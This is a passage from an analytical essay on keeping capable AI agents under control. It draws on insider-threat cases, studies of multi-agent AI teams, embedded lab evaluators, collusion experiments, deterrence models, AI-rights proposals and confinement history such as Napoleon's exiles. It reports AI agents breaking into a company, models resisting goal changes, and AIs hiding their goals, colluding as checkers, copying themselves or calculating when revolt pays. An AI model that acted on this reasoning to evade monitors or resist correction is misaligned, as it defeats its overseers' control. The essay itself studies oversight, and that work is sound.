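An agent can also control the information that all the checks use, as Kerviel did when he answered the bank's enquiries about his own trades. AI makes this harder to prevent, because people can't read everything that a large group of agents writes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of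 the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If those AI agents had shared an aim or a blind spot with the ones under investigation, the researchers might have missed what they were looking for.

The checks may also share a weakness from the start, because they all run on copies of one model. Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Several checks also share a weakness because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the agent. Rost claims that these checks weaken together as the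 capability gap grows.

### Insiders who knew the system

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected cases of betrayal by trusted employees so that nuclear facilities could learn from other organisations' mistakes.

One of their lessons is that insiders can conspire. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, to drive out militants. Officials then moved Sikh bodyguards away from her, but she objected and had them brought back. That October two of them arranged to be on duty together and shot her dead. A second guard is supposed to stop the first, but both had turned against her over the attack on the temple.

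They also warn against relying on background checks, because criminals can coerce honest people. Northern Bank in Belfast required two officials to open its vault, so in December 2004 a gang took hostages from two officials' families to force them to help. The gang stole £26.5 million.

A third lesson is that insiders know the security measures and how to get round them. Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI and spied for Moscow, on and off, from 1979 to 2001. In the late 1980s the bureau asked him to help work out who was betraying its sources, although he was betraying them himself. He later searched the bureau's computer files for signs that anyone suspected him.

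Bunn and Sagan chose to study failures, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often layered checks succeed. Successes, such as a guard reporting a plot instead of joining it, rarely become well known. But the cases show that a second check may be much less independent of the first than it looks on an organisation chart.

Sagan had earlier argued, in a 2004 paper on the problems of redundancy, that extra guards can make each guard less careful. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10% of offences. If each of three inspectors relaxes because the others are there, and misses 50%, together they miss 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is more than the single inspector missed.

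### Teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar problem among AI agents that weren't trying to do anything wrong. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety target, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

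In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

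The pattern reversed on a second task, in which the agents had to build a program that recommended popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a developer can't infer how a team will behave on one task from a single agent's good behaviour, or from the team's good behaviour on another task.

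Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of having agents review each other's work. They gave each programmer a reviewer, had programmers review one another, and had the manager review everyone. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the single-agent level on the sepsis task, and did so for every model but one on the news task.

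The teams' main failing was that each agent left safety to the others. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they saw it missing sick patients, they were more likely to explain this away or ignore it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the sepsis runs. Once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

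The safety lead ran on the same model as its colleagues. This was enough because none of them was working against the principal, and the team only needed someone assigned to check. If every copy had the same hidden aim, the lead would have it too. Relying on a single lead also loses some of the protection of several checks, since anyone who deceives the lead has deceived the team's main safeguard. To keep the benefits of both a single lead and several checks, a principal could make one checker responsible for the whole result and have a different kind of checker review the first.

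### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or criminals. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

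The two companies then agreed to quite different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's position at Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluators include the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, which set out their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes further details of Apollo's agreement.

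| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs |
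| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

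All three groups can tell the public if redactions affect their conclusions. OpenAI also has two other evaluators. METR will study misbehaviour during one large training run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's terms give evaluators far less access than an employee has, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx added that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to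 more people. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

The four evaluators OpenAI has let in may judge independently, but they could all fail in the same way because OpenAI decides what each may see and which employees each may question. If OpenAI left the same fact out of what it gave all four, a fifth evaluator on the same terms would probably miss it too. Transluce's agreement helps guard against this by letting the evaluators report which requests OpenAI refused and by giving their unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

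Anthropic's terms leave METR freer to choose where to look, but readers still have to trust METR, instead of Anthropic, about whatever Anthropic redacts. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, under a separate arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He gave a good reason for the secrecy in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details would have given others a roadmap for going faster.

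Money can also link the checker to the company. *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware) reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its work at OpenAI. But Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Critics compare the arrangement to accounting, where the worst precedent is the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, and more than half of that was for work other than auditing.

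Few groups have the necessary skills, so METR now evaluates both companies. If its methods miss some kind of misbehaviour, they may miss it at both. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so an outsider can at least notice a weakness in the company's own checks. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An AI company can end its evaluators' access by letting a pilot lapse, which a bank can't do because the law gives its examiners their access.

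### When the checkers come to terms

In the cases so far, the checkers wanted to catch misconduct, or at least had no reason to hide it. But capable agents who watch each other might gain more by cooperating to hide it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Institutional AI* (2026) that AI agents can drift into collusion even if each behaves well alone, and that auditing them individually would miss this. They want developers to govern the group as a whole through a "governance graph", a formal set of rules for who may act, what others can observe, what penalty each violation carries and who reviews the evidence. The rules are meant to make it in the agents' interest to obey, whatever their goals.

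The group tested this in a companion paper on a simulated market in which AI agents decide how much to produce. To see why such agents collude, suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they compete, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they agree to make only 3 units each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. A firm that secretly makes 4.5 units while the other makes 3 earns 20.25. That is a one-time gain of 2.25, but if the agreement then collapses, the firm earns 16 instead of 18 in every later round. Firms that expect many more rounds therefore do better to keep the agreement, and to deter them a regulator has to impose penalties averaging more than 2 per firm per round.

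Without governance, the AI agents colluded severely in half of the runs, compared with 5.6% under a governance graph. Instructions that only forbade collusion made no reliable difference. This is encouraging evidence that penalties work better on such agents than rules alone. But a monitor can read a firm's output directly, and it would be much harder to find out whether two AI reviewers had agreed to overlook each other's mistakes, especially if they never discussed it.

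Powerful people have made such bargains. The Roman Republic relied partly on rivalry to stop any one man from dominating it. Around 60 BC, three of its most powerful politicians, Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar, agreed to support each other, and together they got much of what the Senate had refused them separately. Their alliance eventually broke down, and Caesar and Pompey went to war in 49 BC. The Senate did not regain control, because Caesar won and had an army and no equal left to oppose him.

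*Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that Congress checks a president much less when the same party controls both branches. Madison expected ambitious politicians to defend their own branch of government, but they often side with their party instead. Nixon faced a Democratic Congress, although some Republicans also turned against him at the end.

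Mutual suspicion therefore works when a checker gains more from exposing another agent than from protecting it. A principal can encourage exposure and make collusion harder by rewarding true reports, using agents with different origins, and reassigning them before they build trust. But the principal must also be able to tell true accusations from false ones, or an agent could use the system to get rid of an honest rival. And if a group of very capable agents is close to taking over, a reward for informing on them is worth little unless the informer expects the principal to still be able to provide it.

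## Can threats restrain an agent that might win, hide or copy itself?

Threats, like promises of rewards for informers, have little effect if the principal may lose power before carrying them out. An agent that might overpower its principal therefore has less to fear than the official penalty suggests.

### What a threat needs

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with a promise not to harm someone who complies. An intruder who hears "one more step and I'll shoot" will stop only if he believes the guard won't shoot him if he does. So a threat works on an agent that minds the harm, expects to suffer it for disobeying and expects to avoid it by obeying.

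Take first an agent that is sure obedience is safe. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *v*, gains the agent *G* if it succeeds and costs it *P* if it fails, while obedience is worth zero. This is the compliance condition with the failure of the revolt in place of detection, so the agent obeys when

*v* ≤ *P* / (*G* + *P*)

If *G* is 10 and *P* is 40, the agent obeys as long as its chance of winning is at most 80%. To restrain an agent with a 99% chance, the principal has to raise *P* to 990. No penalty restrains an agent that is certain to win, because it will never be punished.

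Now let *q* be the chance that an obedient agent suffers the penalty anyway. Obedience is then worth −*qP*, and the agent obeys when

*v* ≤ (1 − *q*) × *P* / (*G* + *P*)

If *q* is one half, the limit in the example falls from 80% to 40%, and even an unlimited penalty can't raise it above 50%. If *q* is 1, the agent rebels whenever it has any chance of winning, however large the penalty.

According to the Chinese historian Sima Qian, rain delayed a party of conscripts travelling to a frontier post in 209 BC. Two of their leaders, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, told them that the penalty for arriving late was death, so they had nothing to lose by rebelling. The revolt they began helped bring down the Qin dynasty. Qin legal texts that archaeologists found later suggest that the real penalty for lateness was much milder, but the men acted on what they believed it to be.

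### Stopping the attempt or punishing it

In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack. Denial makes the attacker expect to fail, as a bank vault does, and punishment makes him expect to suffer for the attempt, as a prison sentence does. In the formula, denial lowers *v* or *G*, and punishment raises *P*.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of winning a revolt, gains *G* = 10 if it wins, and suffers a punishment of *P* = 40 if it loses. Revolt is then worth 5 to it on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). The principal can reduce that to zero by raising *P* to 90 or by lowering the agent's chance of winning to 80%. Lowering the chance helps even if the agent doesn't fear punishment, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the culprit. Threatening punishment is often cheaper, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas a physical safeguard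 such as a vault has to be paid for whether or not anyone tries to break in.

As the agent's chance of winning rises, the penalty needed to deter it soon exceeds what the principal can impose, because the worst a principal can usually do is take everything the agent has. If a failed revolt is worth 0 to the agent, winning is worth 100 and obedience is worth 5, the agent obeys only while its chance of winning is at most 5%. A principal who can't make failure any worse has to make obedience better, as the ruler did when she made it worth the general's while to serve.

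### Does an AI mind deletion?

The usual threat against an AI is to delete or retrain it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI with long-term goals has reason to resist both, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. The AI need not be conscious or afraid to have this reason. The paper cites tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. But an AI that cares only about its current task would lose little if it were deleted afterwards, and one that expects a successor to pursue the same goal might not mind being deleted at all.

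It is also risky to build an AI that minds deletion enough for the threat to work. Companies routinely replace old models with better ones, and an AI that would behave well to avoid deletion might also resist replacement. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes retirement less like deletion, although a stored model can't pursue goals.

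Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, conclude that legal penalties alone would not deter an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's. The owner will want to shut it down or retrain it anyway, so a court can't threaten it with anything worse than it already expects. This is the case where *q* is 1.

That conclusion is too strong for an AI that can hide its goals. If its owner will never discover those goals as long as it behaves well, *q* may be close to zero, and the threat of deletion gives the AI a reason to keep behaving well. But the threat also gives it a reason to hide its goals, so the owner can't tell an AI with good goals from one that is waiting for a chance to act on bad ones.

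### Punishing something that can copy itself

A prison sentence works partly because the offender is in only one place. Threatening to delete an AI deters it less if a copy would survive, and less still with each extra copy.

Suppose an agent cares only that at least one copy of it survives, and that after a failed revolt its principal has an independent 90% chance of finding each copy. If *G* is 10 and *P* is 40, an agent with one copy obeys as long as its chance of winning is at most 78%. With ten copies, the principal finds them all 35% of the time, and the limit falls to 58%. With fifty copies, the principal almost never finds them all, and the limit falls to 2%.

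The principal could threaten to delete every copy she controls if any of them misbehaves. But if there are 1,000 copies, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving, a copy that obeys still has a 63% chance of being deleted because another misbehaves. The principal can no longer credibly promise to spare copies that obey, and the limit falls from 80% to about 29%.

Medieval English law put men into groups of about ten and fined the group if it failed to hand over a member who had committed a crime, so innocent members could avoid the fine by handing him over. A principal could similarly spare copies of an AI that report an offending copy. This would work only if each copy cared more about its own survival than about helping the others, and copies with the same goals might not. Salib and Goldstein say that identical copies able to coordinate are best treated as a single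 decision-maker, and they would deny AIs a right to reproduce.

### Courts, owners and developers

Courts punish whoever broke the law, which assumes that they can identify the offender and enforce a penalty. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who assigns the work of a start-up to several AI agents and then leaves them unsupervised. One collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of use, another may copy a patented design, and a third may mislead investors with its forecasts. The agents have no legal personality, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for acts he neither ordered nor knew about. Kolt says the agents are still subjects of the law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or break it.

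One possible answer is to make the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, objects that this would protect manufacturers. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, could tell victims to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. He would keep responsibility with the makers and users, and require them to oversee their systems and show that they could pay for any harm. He doubts that liability or sanctions would restrain a superintelligence, since they work only if the state can compel obedience.

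Owners and developers are much easier to threaten than their AI, because they have money and reputations and courts can find them. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would save society 50 times its cost. Regulators can reduce this problem by fining companies that lack safeguards before they cause damage, while they can still pay.

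Threatening the owner also doesn't change what the AI wants. An owner who fears liability will monitor the AI more closely and give it less access, so the threat can strengthen these other means of control. But it won't help if the AI can already defeat them.

### What force gets out of workers

People have used threats to extract work for thousands of years, and economists have studied when this is profitable. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished work that mostly needs effort from work that mostly needs care. Pain can make people dig or carry faster, but it is much less useful for careful work, because fear makes people clumsier and a resentful worker can do expensive damage.

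The division of labour at Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, fits this pattern. In the late colonial period, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. Plantation owners in the Americas instead adapted the work to coercion. According to the National Humanities Center, they divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise in detail. For work that needed more judgment, Roman owners often relied on rewards. In *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, Temin (2001) argues that owners freed slaves so often that slaves had a good reason to cooperate.

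Fenoaltea's figures show how much more damage a careless worker could do in some jobs than in others. In the American South in 1860, the property that needed careful handling was worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements that one slave could tend had cost about five times a slave's price. An AI agent with access to a company's software may cost a few dollars an hour to run, yet be able to ruin property worth millions.

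The Soviet Union used both methods on the same man. The police arrested the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in 1938 and sent him to a gold mine in Kolyma, where he nearly died. In 1940 they moved him to a prison design office in Moscow under the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, who was also a prisoner. The engineers there ate far better than labourers in the camps and could hope to earn release through good work. They designed the Tu-2, a successful bomber, and the state freed Tupolev in 1941 and Korolev in 1944. So coercion can produce excellent skilled work, at least when the prisoners can earn their freedom and, as here, share an enemy with their captors. Other engineers also understood the prisoners' work well enough to notice a deliberate mistake, which may not be true of people who supervise a superintelligence.

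### Outside options and hidden sabotage

Workers are harder to coerce when they have somewhere better to go. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2009) models an employer who can spend money on "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated papers and anything else that makes it harder to leave. If a worker could earn 10 elsewhere and the guns reduce the value of leaving by 7, the employer only has to offer terms worth 3. If the worker could earn 100 elsewhere, the employer has to offer 93 even with the same guns. Workers with better alternatives therefore suffer less coercion, which may help explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe, where serfs could escape to the towns, and grew harsher in Eastern Europe, where towns offered fewer jobs.

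More capable AI agents will probably have better alternatives, such as earning money on rented computers or working for a rival. A principal would then have to spend more and more on restricting them, or offer them better terms.

In the same model, coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more useful to their current employer, because more productive employers use more coercion. They prefer skills that would help them elsewhere. This gives an AI under threat another reason to hide what it can do.

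Punishing failure also penalizes honest agents when honest work sometimes fails. Suppose an honest programmer's work fails 10% of the time and a saboteur's fails 20% of the time, and nobody can tell the two kinds of failure apart. With a penalty of 10 for each failure, the honest programmer loses 1 per job on average and the saboteur loses 2, so the penalty deters only sabotage worth less than 1. A bonus of 10 for each success creates the same difference, since honest work earns 9 on average and sabotage earns 8. But the honest programmer gains by staying under the bonus scheme, whereas relying on penalties gives even honest agents a reason to leave or rebel.

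### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their proposal is for AIs roughly as capable as people, including some that are considerably weaker or stronger. Such an AI might win a fight with humanity but couldn't be sure of it.

They begin with a game in which an AI and humanity can each attack the other or leave it alone. For humanity, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

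| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

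A right not to be deleted could give an AI reason to obey, but this outcome is fragile. Suppose the law makes people treat an obedient AI well enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 1,500, which lowers their own from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer making it work for them to leaving it alone. But if an unopposed attack is worth only 3,999 to people, they can't give the AI the 1,000 it needs to obey and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The promise of better treatment is also hard to believe, because every improvement for the AI leaves people worse off, so they will always be tempted to break it.

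Trade differs because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on somebody's computers. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but it can't enforce a contract in which the two sides agree not to destroy each other, because the winner could ignore the court. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 deals are worth more to each than the 5,000 it could gain from an unopposed attack. Peace is then the best choice for each side if it expects the other to keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate the AI, so that the offer is a believable sign of good intentions.

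These rights would also help threats work. An AI that owns property and has customers can lose them, so courts could fine it or ban it from a market, with small penalties for small offences. This partly answers Chesterman's complaint that a machine has nothing to pay with. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalties on how much an offence helped the AI gain power, since an AI secretly preparing for a takeover may do no harm at first.

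They assume that the trade will last. They leave out discounting, which counts future gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. But more deals aren't always enough. If each deal has a chance *x* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*x*, which reaches 5,000 only if *x* is at most 0.06%. With one deal a day, that is about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. The payoffs are invented, so 20% isn't an estimate, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has much less reason to wait for the gains from peaceful trade.

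Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade is associated with peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners, and none of these cases shows what happens when one side is vastly more capable than the other.

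### Why trade with someone you could rob?

An agent that can take whatever it wants has little reason to pay for it. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to look after its computers, even if it could do the job better itself.

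They admit that this works only if people don't need the resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI short of chips could give them other things and save its chips for mathematics. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive.

Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer gains from hiring the accountant, but it doesn't explain why the lawyer wouldn't rob the accountant instead. A victorious AI could also force people to work instead of paying them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employers and workers, yet employers still use it when they benefit. The gains from trade therefore don't guarantee that the stronger side will choose to trade. If Fenoaltea is right, people would be safer if the AI needed careful work from them, such as maintaining expensive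 machines that a resentful worker could ruin. But an AI that could watch every worker closely would have less reason to fear sabotage than a Roman landowner did.

Salib and Goldstein's other reply is that war destroys some of what both sides want. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each expects 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. The same reasoning applies when the sides are unequal, but the weaker side gets worse terms. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning the same war, it expects 79.2% from fighting and people expect 0.8%. Both sides would then do better with any division that leaves people between 0.8% and 20.8%. If war would destroy only 1% and the AI were certain to win, people could keep at most 1%. They might still live well on that if the economy had grown enormously, as Hanson expects,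 but they would have no way to demand more.

People could make victory less valuable by preparing to destroy what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This lowers *G* in the formula, so unlike an ordinary penalty, it could restrain even an AI that was certain to win. The AI would have to be unable to disable the system first, and the system would have to be very unlikely to go off by accident.

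Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would stop an AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses, but they say that granting it rights would do no harm either, because "we are dead either way". The more serious danger is that an AI with a modest chance of winning would use its rights to grow rich, buy computing power and become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence, and would take away the rights of any that did. These bans also rely on threats, so people would have to notice violations and punish them while they could still defeat the AI.

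## What confinement has achieved against very able people and AI systems

Confinement can work even on an agent that fears nothing, so it is a fairly direct test of whether capability still gives an agent power when its access is cut. Napoleon Bonaparte's confinement offers an unusually good comparison, because his enemies held him on two islands in turn, under very different rules, and he was about equally able both times.

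### Napoleon's two islands

In April 1814 the powers that had defeated Napoleon made him ruler of Elba, about 10 kilometres from the Italian mainland. The treaty let him bring several hundred of his own soldiers and promised him 2 million francs a year from France. A British colonel, Neil Campbell, went with him, but Britain's foreign minister insisted that Napoleon have complete freedom on the island. Campbell was away in Italy on 26 February 1815, when Napoleon sailed for France. Royal troops blocked his road near Grenoble, but they joined him after he walked up to them and dared them to shoot him. He entered Paris 22 days after leaving Elba.

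After Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo in June 1815, the British sent him to St Helena, in the South Atlantic. He died there in May 1821, after five and a half years on the island.

| | Elba | St Helena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | About 1,000, under his command | 1,500 to 2,000, under British command |
| Ships | His own 18-gun warship; one British ship, which Campbell had taken to Italy | British patrols around the island; none of his own |
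| Distance | Three days' sail from France | 1,900 km from Africa and about ten weeks' sail from England |
| Letters | No British controls | The governor opened them |
| Supporters | Relatives, and visitors with news from France | 27 companions, some of whom later left; visitors needed permission |

Soldiers and ships probably mattered most in confining Napoleon. On Elba the armed men around him obeyed him, so once Campbell had left with the only British ship, no one there could stop him from leaving. To escape from St Helena, he would have had to get past a garrison larger than the force he took to France, evade the patrols and cross an ocean.

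Distance also made planning harder. In February 1815 a visitor to Elba told Napoleon that the French army was discontented, and he could act on the news within days. On St Helena, he would have waited about five months for a supporter in Europe to answer a question.

The rules about letters seem to have achieved less, because Napoleon's companions found people to smuggle mail past the governor. An officer was also supposed to see Napoleon twice a day, but Napoleon stayed indoors, and sometimes the officer didn't see him for days.

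Napoleon also had less reason to stay on Elba. France never paid him the 2 million francs the treaty promised, his soldiers used up more than half of the island's treasury, and he heard rumours that the powers might move him somewhere more remote. He could therefore expect to suffer even if he kept to the treaty, and threats work badly on an agent in that position.

The comparison isn't perfect. Allied troops occupied part of France until 1818, and Napoleon was ill for much of his second exile. He seems never to have seriously tried to escape, and for a while he hoped that a new British government would let him leave. The exile also lasted only five and a half years, and a prison with a 10% chance of failing each year would hold someone that long about 56% of the time (0.9^5.5).

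Even so, the two exiles fit Luuk's model, in which an agent can do nothing without access. Napoleon, one of the ablest generals in Europe, had a thousand soldiers and a ship in his first exile, and he used them to take over France in three weeks. In his second exile he had neither, and he could not ride far across a small island without an escort.

The British kept Napoleon away from France, but they did not end his influence there. Emmanuel de Las Cases, one of his companions, wrote down their conversations and published them in 1823. The book was a great success and helped turn Napoleon into a legend, which helped his nephew win the French presidency in 1848.

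### Running an organisation from a cell

Some prisoners have held power over people outside prison. The Mexican Mafia, a gang that prisoners founded in California in the 1950s, has only a few hundred full members, many of them in prison. Yet it collects a share of drug sales from street gangs across southern California. The political economist David Skarbek explained that dealers pay because they expect to go to prison eventually, and the gang can protect them there or have them beaten.

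Suppose a drug dealer thinks he has a 40% chance of going to prison in the next few years, and that a beating there would be as bad for him as losing $25,000. He would pay a prison gang up to $10,000 to avoid it. If his chance of prison were 4%, he would pay at most $1,000. Prison gangs can therefore tax drug dealers much more easily than shopkeepers, who are less likely to be imprisoned. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing concluded that mass arrests and longer sentences can make prison gangs stronger, because more people outside then expect to end up where the gangs can hurt them.

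Lessing has also studied the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), which prisoners in the Brazilian state of São Paulo founded in 1993. He and Graham Denyer Willis examined records the authorities had seized from the group, and found a drug business that supplied dealers on credit and kept careful accounts. The PCC's leaders ran the business from prison, often by mobile phone.

In May 2006 the state moved hundreds of suspected PCC members to a remote prison to isolate them. The PCC responded with revolts in more than 70 prisons and attacks that killed dozens of police officers and guards. Hundreds of other people died in the following days, many of them killed by police. The leaders stayed in prison, but people outside still carried out their orders.

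### What stricter isolation changed

Italy has cut Mafia bosses off much more thoroughly. Since 1992 it has usually limited many of them to one hour-long visit a month, behind glass, and censored their letters. Salvatore Riina, the head of the Sicilian Mafia, lived under these restrictions from his arrest in January 1993 until he died in 2017. Prosecutors believe the organisation's governing commission did not meet again until 2018. Isolation seems to have stopped Riina from running the Mafia normally, and his rank kept anyone else from formally replacing him.

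This led to serious harm. In 1993 Riina's allies set off bombs in Florence, Rome and Milan that killed ten people, partly to make the government relax the regime. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that Italy had treated another boss, Bernardo Provenzano, inhumanly by renewing the restrictions when his mind was already failing.

Isolating prisoners in California caused similar suffering but achieved less. Pelican Bay prison kept suspected gang members alone in windowless cells for more than 22 hours a day, some for over 20 years. Leaders of rival gangs were cut off from almost everyone except each other, but from neighbouring cells they agreed on a truce and organised a hunger strike that about 30,000 prisoners across the state joined in July 2013.

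The Mexican drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, like Napoleon, was held under two very different systems. He escaped from high-security prisons in Mexico in 2001 and 2015, with the help of corrupt staff and an organisation rich enough to dig a mile-long tunnel. Mexico extradited him to the United States in 2017. Since 2019 he has been in a federal prison in Colorado, with strict limits on whom he may contact, and he has not escaped. However, isolating him did not stop his cartel from operating.

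A government can isolate Riina or Guzmán because it doesn't need anything from him. An AI's owner is paying for its answers, and a dishonest AI could use those answers to influence people. An AI that advises thousands of people has far more contact with the outside world than any prisoner described here.

### Small groups that defeated empires

Even very able people can do little in prison because they lack access, but some conquests seem to show that a small group with limited access can do a great deal. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, used three of these conquests to argue against the view that an agent would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases didn't prove anything about AI.

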